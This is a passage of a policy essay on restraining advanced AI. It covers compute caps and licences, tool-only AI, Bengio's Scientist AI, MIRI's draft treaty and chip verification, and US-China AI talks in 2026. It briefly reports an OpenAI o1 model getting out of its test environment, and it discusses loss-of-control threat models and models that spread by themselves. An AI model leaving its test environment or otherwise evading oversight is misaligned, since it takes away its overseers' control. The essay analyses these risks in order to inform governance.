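The case for watching everyone depends on whether future inventions will make mass destruction easy. Huemer (2020) expects that they will, because a technology that becomes better at doing good usually becomes better at doing harm. A knife that cuts broccoli easily also cuts flesh. He reasons that if progress continues long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply. Hanson (2018) doubted this trend in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, and warned against relying too much on governance.

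Huemer's extrapolation leaves out defences, which also improve. Whether a technology devastates civilisation depends partly on what people have already invented to protect themselves, so the same ball could be black if drawn early and grey if drawn late. Bostrom accepts that new protections can close vulnerabilities. He also says the urn would be more realistic if the balls' textures gave clues to their colour. But if people can often recognise a dangerous invention before they make it, they can restrict that invention without restricting the rest of life.

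Bostrom gives examples of such restrictions in biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. Governments could also license amateur biologists and check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories. He cautions that these measures cover only some dangers and might work only for a while.

These measures would be too narrow for a black ball nobody expected, but people have discussed superintelligence since the 1960s and know roughly what its developers need. Inspectors could therefore monitor large collections of chips instead of people, which would be far less intrusive than freedom tags. But if better methods ever made superintelligence possible on an ordinary computer, governments would have to choose between watching everyone and giving up the limit.

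## Building tools instead of general agents

Governments would have less need to watch everyone if they could limit what companies build. A cap on compute applies equally to a medical model and a general agent if training them takes the same number of operations. Some researchers would instead let companies build tools, which answer questions or do narrow jobs, but not general agents, which pursue goals across many kinds of work with little supervision. If tools provided most of the benefits of AI, fewer people would have a reason to break the limit.

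### Where Aguirre locates the danger

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, sets out the main proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence:

- An autonomous system can carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It also counts as autonomous if somebody could easily modify it to do so.
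- A general system does many kinds of work, including work its developers did not train it for, and can learn more.
- An intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than experts do, but it does nothing else. Aguirre classifies GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as general but neither autonomous nor expert.

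Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine high generality, intelligence and autonomy. A narrow system can't take over unrelated work, a weak one makes poor plans, and a passive one needs a person to act on its answers. A system with none of these limits could replace a person completely, and many such systems could replace a company or a government. He expects that nobody could control AI far beyond human ability, so a country that built it first would lose power. If governments believed this, Vinge's argument would lose its premise that each advance gives its maker an advantage.

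This is a better account of how people might lose control of AI than of how they might misuse it. Aguirre makes an exception for an expert virology system, which he would regulate more strictly even if it were narrow and passive.

### Counting, caps, liability and licences

Aguirre would first require developers to report any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. A company that trained a small model on the output of a large one would have to count the compute for both. Otherwise it could release the small model without disclosing the huge training run behind it.

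He would then cap training at 10^27 FLOP, more than any model had used when he wrote, and running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. He estimates that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in steps, used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on puzzles that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. o3 would therefore need roughly 10^20 FLOP per second to match human speed, so the cap would keep a system that needs as much computation as o3 from thinking much faster than a person.

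Algorithmic progress would weaken both caps. Aguirre cites a finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in five years, which is only the level at which reporting starts. He accepts that the cap would soon stop being useful if the most capable models improved as quickly, and he would let an international agency lower it.

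His third measure is strict liability for systems with all three properties. Their developers would have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, at least ten times below the compute caps, or reliably controllable. Lawmakers could introduce this quickly because they would not need detailed technical standards first. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, so he adds licences:

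| Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

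A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A company could still build AGI under this scheme if it could guarantee that people would stay in control. Engineers can prove such properties only for fairly short programs, so for now the rule would work almost like a ban. Aguirre leaves open whether people should build controllable AGI one day, so his proposal amounts to a long pause.

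### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, whose assemblers had alarmed Joy, questioned whether advanced AI had to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a particular task. Each service delivers a limited result with limited time and resources. A superhuman translator, for example, might need to know a lot about history and engineering, but its job would end when it delivered the text.

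The collection would be general because some of its services would develop others. If a customer wanted something new, development services would gather data, then train and test a system to provide it. No single machine would need every ability or a lasting goal of its own.

Drexler was mainly making a forecast. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, he called the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The framework contains little to stop somebody from connecting the services to make an agent. Some customers would want an agent rather than a bounded service, such as a person who wants an AI to make money by whatever means it can find, with hardly any supervision.

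Drexler also expected automated research to lead to recursive improvement, with AI services making better AI services. A complete set of these services could surpass people at every task and drive further progress, which would be a singularity without a general agent. A civilisation that wanted to stop short of one would have to restrict the services that improve AI.

Aguirre borrows the idea of combining many limited parts in a system that people can monitor. He thinks compute caps would encourage companies to do this, because they could no longer get the same abilities by training one enormous model.

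### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a single system that could be both general and highly intelligent but would have no goals and could act only by answering questions. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and his colleagues say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent and want many things, but cannot move to achieve them.

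It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories about what caused the observed data, giving more weight to simple theories that fit the data well. An inference machine would use all the theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Suppose the world model gives 70 per cent weight to a theory on which a drug has a 90 per cent chance of working, and 30 per cent to a theory on which the chance is 20 per cent. The inference machine would output 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 per cent.

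Today's chatbots learn by imitating human writing and by producing answers that people rate highly. Bengio and colleagues fear that both methods can teach a model to deceive. The Scientist AI they propose would treat a sentence in its training data only as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would estimate separately whether it was true.

The design also has to stop the machine from steering events through its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail could make customers withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Users could therefore ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. The machine would also keep no memory between questions in which to store a plan.

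Bengio and colleagues think a hidden goal is unlikely to appear by chance, because it would make a theory longer and the machine assigns longer theories a lower initial probability. Ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any data were considered. This is reassuring only if training comes close to the ideal calculation. Real neural networks approximate it, and the researchers say the problem needs further study. Their paper sets out a research plan and does not report on a working machine.

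They also hope that a Scientist AI would help people find out whether safe superintelligence is possible and, if so, how to build it. The design could make a pause safer and more productive, but it is not itself a reason to stop for good.

### Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

Developing tools before agents is an example of differential technological development, Bostrom's policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This policy is less demanding than relinquishment because it can help even if Vinge is right that every possible technology will eventually arrive. For example, if an engineered virus and a vaccine against it will both be developed, a country is much better off getting the vaccine first.

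Aguirre wants the American government to pay for secure AI chips, methods of proving that software has certain properties, and rewriting existing software to make it harder to hack. These would make a limit on agents easier to enforce and reduce the damage if somebody broke it.

If agents are coming anyway, it might instead be safer to develop them early, while the available tools are still weak. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the EA Forum, compares language models that can plan but do not act to a stock of unused chips. The better these models become, the more dangerous the first capable agent will be, because it can use their plans immediately.

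That advice is sensible only if a limit on agents is bound to fail. If the limit holds, good planning tools are useful and the overhang does no harm. But if the limit failed after fifty years of improving tools, civilisation could face a far more capable agent than if it had failed after five. Its defences would have improved too, and nobody knows whether the better defences or the more capable agent would matter more.

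### Why tools tend to become agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the difference between a tool and an agent with Google Maps. The program works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky found this encouraging because programmers could leave out the last step. But for the same reason, somebody else could easily add it.

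*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on gwern.net, gives two reasons why people will replace tools with agents. The first is speed. If a person accounts for half the time it takes to make a trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. In general, if people take up a fraction *p* of the time, improving the machine can never make the whole process more than 1/*p* times as fast. As the machine improves, its owner therefore gains more from removing the person. The second reason is that people may stop being useful for checking the machine's work. In "advanced chess", in which each player has the help of a program, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games.

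The other reason is that agents can learn better. A system that chooses its own data or runs its own experiments can concentrate on what it does not yet know. An agent can also choose not to act when acting does not help, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

This second argument uses "action" broadly enough to include a neural network's choice of which part of a picture to examine, but that choice gives the network no goals in the outside world. A Scientist AI could also choose useful experiments without wanting anything from them. So the essay gives good reasons to expect tools to make more choices, but does not prove that every good tool must become an agent in the dangerous sense.

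A Scientist AI would still be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how somebody could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, have other software carry out each answer, and feed back the results. A short program could run this loop. The AI might even recommend being used this way. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if a user asks for the best plan their resources allow, those resources include the AI, so the best plan could well be to let it act.

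Bengio and colleagues propose using a separate copy of the Scientist AI to refuse dangerous requests, but they admit that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties. Someone who stole the model could run it without that copy. Companies might leave it out too, because, as Vinge argued, strict safety rules are a competitive handicap.

### The spread of agents in 2025 and 2026

So far the market has mostly developed as the critics of tool AI predicted. Within weeks of OpenAI opening access to its GPT-3 model in June 2020, somebody connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it run by itself. Aguirre notes that AI companies informally named 2025 "the year of the agent". OpenAI released Operator, which uses websites on a person's behalf, and Deep Research, which searches the internet in many steps and writes a report. Anthropic's claim that Claude now leads part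 of the company's research also fits the critics' prediction.

*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that companies make agents because customers want them. It adds that training a model to solve harder problems tends to make it take more initiative, whether or not its developers want this. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, got out of its test environment to repair something broken.

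Drexler's forecast has been moderately accurate. Many agents work on one bounded task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and then stop. But he expected many separate systems to do these tasks, and one general model now does thousands of them. He wrote in 2023 that his overall picture still fitted reality, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

These agents spread while few laws restricted them, so their success is poor evidence of whether a law could stop them, though it is good evidence of what customers want. Aguirre's reply to the economic argument is to change the incentives, since an agent that saves a company some wages is a bad investment if it exposes the directors to prison. This would work only where the law applied, and a rival country could still allow agents. Bengio and colleagues also see global coordination as the only way out of the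 race, and hope that governments will agree more easily if they can have most of the benefits safely.

Aguirre's definition of autonomy deals with the added-software problem, because it covers any system that somebody could easily turn into an agent. But it also covers most leading general models, even those sold only as chatbots, so hardly any system would qualify as expert, general and passive. Aguirre suggests that developers could make such a system by limiting its ability to plan, or by training it to avoid questions about what to do, but he concedes that this may be hard. Unless they succeed, his rules would mainly allow narrow experts and general models that fall short of human experts. Companies already sell agents built on stronger models, so governments would have to take products away from their users, which is much harder than preventing an invention.

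The tools-only path therefore needs nearly as much enforcement as an outright ban on AGI. But people would give up less by obeying it, so they would be less tempted to cheat.

### Where the line would fall in a drug laboratory

A company might train a model to predict which molecules will block a protein involved in a disease. The model would be expert but narrow, and chemists would decide what to do with its predictions. It would probably need little compute. Aguirre says AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so neither his reporting rule nor his caps would affect it.

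The company then asks the model to plan experiments. Bengio and colleagues propose that it choose the experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty the most. Suppose two theories of how a drug works are equally likely. An experiment that is certain to reveal the right one provides one bit of information, while an experiment that points to the right one only 60 per cent of the time provides about 0.03 bits. The model can make this calculation without having a preference between the theories. If chemists review the plan and run the experiments themselves, the model is still a tool.

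Next, the company connects the model to laboratory robots and lets it run one experiment after another. The model is now an agent and is strong in two of Aguirre's three properties, so it would need registration, a safety case and audits. Bengio and colleagues give a drug-discovery robot as an example of a narrow agent that might be safe to operate if it could do nothing outside its specialised job.

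Finally, the company replaces the narrow model with a general one that reads the scientific literature, writes its own software and orders chemicals online. The robots and the purpose are the same, but the system now has all three properties. This change crosses Aguirre's line, though an inspector who looked only at the laboratory might not notice it.

The pressure to let a planning tool act without approval would depend on how long the experiments took. If a round of experiments takes a week and a chemist needs an hour to approve the next one, the check adds only about 0.6 per cent to the time. If faster robots cut each round to two hours, the same check would add 50 per cent, and the company would have a strong reason to drop it.

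## A treaty that halts AI development: the MIRI draft of 2025

If one country restricts AI agents or compute, the others can carry on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty that would bind them all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop progress before AI systems can automate AI research. Civilisation would then have roughly the AI it has now, plus better narrow tools.

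The MIRI draft agrees with Vinge that a country gains little by stopping alone. It estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore lead a coalition and bring in the rest of the world by offering access to AI chips to countries that joined and sanctioning those that refused.

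### What the draft would ban and allow

An Executive Council would run the treaty. Its members would at first be only the United States and China, and each member would have a veto. A technical body under it would coordinate inspections and could tighten the rules at once in an emergency. Such changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
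| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a thousandth of Aguirre's, and well below the training compute of leading models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they expect better methods to produce more capable models from the same compute. The treaty would ban the general model in the introduction, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but a hospital could train the scan reader, which takes 6 × 10^19, without reporting it.

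Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing models, including the current versions of ChatGPT. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap, and anyone could download many of them, so a ban on using them would have failed. Developers could still build narrow systems for uses such as self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and drug discovery, and the technical body could let a safe project exceed the cap under supervision.

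The halt has no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might end when:

- researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend
- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models
- a single project, monitored by the whole world, is ready to develop AI cautiously

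World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft therefore proposes a pause, not a permanent ban, but its conditions leave much room for disagreement. Raising the thresholds would require both governments' consent, so either could prolong the pause as long as the other stayed in the treaty.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a forbidden project, by force if necessary, and the draft treats this as self-defence. The draft also assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

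### Finding the chips and watching what they do

The treaty would limit hardware as well as training. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, Nvidia's widely used AI chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and move them into declared sites. Owners would keep their chips, and big data centres could stay where they were. A company with a small cluster over the limit might have to move it into a larger centre and use it remotely.

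Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, because of its size and power use, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The 16-chip limit is therefore far too low for searches to enforce reliably, so governments would depend on sales records, police work and informants.

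New chips would be easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. The council could also limit yearly production, so that no country could build up a large stock of computing power and then leave the treaty.

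Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but that most other methods need years of research. One of the more promising methods is to connect groups of chips with slow cables. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions in text sends out very little. Slow cables would therefore let people use existing models but make training a large new one very inefficient.

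The treaty would leave inspectors very little room for error. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, would take roughly 690,000 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. A centre with 10,000 such chips has almost 88 million chip-hours in a year, so an owner who hid 0.8 per cent of them could complete a forbidden training run. In a centre with 100,000 chips, the owner would need to hide only 0.08 per cent. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs to check the owner's records, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. If they could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

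A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which this article is modelled, makes inspections harder to block, because stopping one takes a three-quarters majority of its council. A veto would still look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other.

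### How better methods would undo a limit on chips

Sixteen H100s at the speed used above perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume that the cheat uses less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, and keeps the chips busier. Both estimates are long enough that few people would want to break the rule with an unmonitored cluster.

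Algorithmic progress would change this quickly. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. After five years at that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 243, so a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21. The same 16 chips could complete that run in about a week, and it would be legal because it would fall below the level at which monitoring starts.

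The decline could also be much faster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the high estimate, one year of decline would cut the five years to a month. That rate could hardly last, because five years of it would cut the time to a fraction of a second, but one or two years would be enough to wreck the treaty.

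A dangerous capability might need far more than 10^24 FLOP, but with threefold progress each year, even a thousandfold higher requirement would delay the problem by little more than six years. If the capability took 10^27 FLOP today, 16 chips would need about 5,000 years to reach it. After ten years of such progress, they would need about a month.

Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. Regulators who lowered the threshold a little each year could suddenly fall behind.

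### Why the draft restricts research

Regulators could respond by continuing to lower the chip limit, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They therefore propose restricting research into better methods, although they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

The restrictions would cover better ways of training general models, methods of spreading a training run across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. They could extend to different approaches to AI, such as copying the structure of the brain, if those seemed likely to produce superintelligence. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Research on a particular application could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

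This line is hard to draw because methods found in medical work can also improve general models. The draft leaves such cases to a research division of the technical body, whose rulings would determine in practice how much of computer science the treaty affected.

American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked, and placing auditors in some organisations. Anyone who reported a violation could get asylum abroad. Inspectors would also examine permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of secret research.

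Scher and colleagues think this is practical because few people do the work that matters. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Keeping experts occupied also has a precedent. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they would have less reason to sell their knowledge.

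But the number of people who could do useful research might be much larger. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical training. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years despite its size, though it never faced inspections like these. Scher and colleagues admit a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. The restrictions would probably slow research a great deal by depriving it of money, publication and respectable careers, but they could hardly stop it completely.

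### Whether a shortage of chips would slow research anyway

If researchers need a lot of compute to find better methods, a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress by itself, and governments could leave most research unrestricted. Two recent studies offer conflicting evidence.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used in the published experiments behind 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, and a quarter of the innovations took a negligible amount. A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the 36, so he concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

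Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a mathematical model in which compute matters far more. They measure capability by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model:

- The time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by *A*, which measures how much better methods stretch that compute.
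- Methods improve at a rate proportional to *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*, where *E* is the compute used for experiments. A higher *β* means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a higher *λ* means that extra experiments help more.
- Once growth settles down, *A* grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as *E*, in percentage terms.
- Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model implies that *Y* is proportional to a fixed power *γ* of *A* × *C*.

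If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate *g*, the time horizon grows at *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*)*g*. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI systems that succeed at half of month-long tasks would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

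The treaty would freeze compute, and the model gives a rough estimate of the effect on *A*. Suppose *β* is 1, a value chosen here only for simplicity, and methods are improving threefold a year when the freeze begins. They would then improve by a constant amount each year instead of a constant factor. After five years they would be 6.5 times better, compared with 243 times without the freeze. The 16 chips would still need about nine months for a run that they could otherwise complete in a week.

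The studies disagree partly because they count compute differently. Barnett counted the published experiments behind each success, but not the failed attempts or the later tests on larger models. Whitfill and colleagues included all experimental compute. Barnett's figures therefore understate how much compute the research used, although researchers who were short of chips would also waste less. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, he also found that the compute behind new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, half of the innovations made in 2028 would need more than about 1,000 H100s, so a strict cap would block more research than it would have in the past.

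The bigger disagreement is over whether additional researchers, human or artificial, would speed up algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume they would not, because compute alone limits it. This assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven purely by better software. They tested the link between training compute and time horizon on two families of models and found a reasonably good fit, but this does not test their assumption about research. In an appendix they let labour matter too, and find that methods can keep improving at a steady rate with frozen compute if the supply of researchers keeps growing. The treaty would let people keep running existing models, so AI researchers could be a large part of that supply.

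A compute cap would probably slow research somewhat, but a treaty that relied on that slowdown could fail badly if AI systems became good researchers. The case for restricting research directly is therefore fairly strong, even though Whitfill and colleagues may be right.

### What would put restraint out of reach

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks what could take away the option of a treaty before governments decide they want one. He lists 15 developments and judges how easily people could reverse each of them:

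| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches that need much less compute, or that gain ability from longer running; the creation or release of a dangerous model; the release of a model that can survive and spread by itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; chip production in too many places; training across many small sites; failure of the limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China |
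| Possible | Ways of defeating the chip monitors; political influence of AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; unwillingness to punish violations |

Most of the political obstacles are in the last two rows, while the irreversible changes are almost all in knowledge and software. Waiting for better politics is therefore risky, because governments that later changed their minds about inspections could not undo the progress made in the meantime.

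The creation of a dangerous model is especially important because a few chips can run a leading model that might have taken 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could therefore probably run a model that it could never have trained. Barnett counts as dangerous any model that could do enough AI research to produce a more dangerous successor.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Developers also make copies on many machines during training, so even an honest company could not prove to a rival government that it had destroyed them all. Inspectors would then have to monitor the use of every cluster that could run the model, which would be far more intrusive than checking for large training runs.

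This is already a difficulty for the MIRI draft. It allows people to run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR estimates that by late 2026 Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. These models may still be a long way from replacing researchers, but negotiators who signed the treaty today would have to decide whether to monitor their use too, and each new generation of models would make monitoring more necessary.

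Barnett admits that nobody can say exactly when the window closes. Developers might discover only after training a model that it can automate research. He therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and funding research on monitoring. These steps cost much less than a halt and would be useful even to a government that only wanted to slow AI down. But his uncertainty also weakens the case for urgency, because an argument based on an unknown deadline would sound just as convincing ten years too early.

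### Objections and the answers to them

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that monitors computers and researchers. They reply that the current race is more dangerous, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. This argument for the treaty is weaker if superintelligence is a long way off, since the surveillance would begin at once.

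The treaty would leave competing governments in place, so it avoids the conditions Caplan thought most likely to make tyranny permanent. But AI researchers would lose considerable freedom. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A similar rule in the United States makes some nuclear information secret even when private citizens discover it, and it is still unsettled whether that rule violates the right to free speech.

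They also accept that a halt would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the United States' technological lead. They answer that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, a figure they consider common among experts, would be unacceptable in any other field. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, which reduces the loss but would not help those who hoped that more capable AI would cure their illness.

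Some people would prefer a short pause, during which AI systems could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be too weak to solve alignment and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. They accept that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, but want a treaty that could last longer if alignment proved difficult.

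Scher and colleagues' reply on political will is less satisfactory. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and argue that leaders who understood the danger would act. But, as with nuclear disarmament, understanding the danger may not be enough. They also propose to build up to the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. This is more realistic, although it might be too late for a halt by the time the later stages are reached.

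The technical case for the treaty also needs more outside scrutiny. MIRI researchers wrote the draft, the study of verification and both of Barnett's papers. The institute is committed to the view that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. This is no reason to reject their calculations, but people with no stake in the conclusion should test how well inspectors could find hidden chips.

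### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The US and China, which would have to lead the coalition, have started to talk about AI. Their negotiators discussed it during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After a summit later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the dialogue is specifically about superintelligence.

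The dialogue has modest aims. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who expects the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. The two governments also plan a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. As of 17 November, the next talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

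Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. China's state news agency reported that Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither commitment would limit the training of larger models, so a country could honour both and still build a superintelligence, provided it kept people in charge of its weapons.

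The incident channel could still be a first step toward a treaty. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. A treaty would need similar reporting, and officials who had handled a real incident together might find it easier to negotiate inspections.

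Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, is more pessimistic and thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a freeze. Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

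On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In the short run this may help a future treaty by keeping more of the world's chips in places that are easy to find. But it also gives China another reason to build its own chip industry. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was developing its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor two supply chains and will need China's permission to enter one of them.

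## Nuclear restraint and the threat of sabotage

Even if the United States and China never agree on a treaty, fear of each other might keep both from building superintelligence. During the Cold War, each superpower knew that a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation, and neither attacked. Some writers now expect states to deter one another similarly, by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too close to superintelligence. The nuclear record only partly supports this idea, because states have shown far more restraint in using nuclear weapons than in building them.

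### What states gave up and what they kept

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before inspections began, and refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the Baruch Plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

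Each side's position was understandable, since whoever moved first would have been exposed if the other cheated. Negotiators would face the same difficulty over AI, because they would have to ask the leading country to stop while it was ahead and its rival to admit inspectors before catching up.

The superpowers then built tens of thousands of warheads. The threat of a "second strike" kept them from using these. Enough weapons would survive any attack, on submarines for example, to destroy the attacker, so striking first would gain nothing. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but this kind of deterrence did not stop anyone from developing bigger bombs and better missiles.

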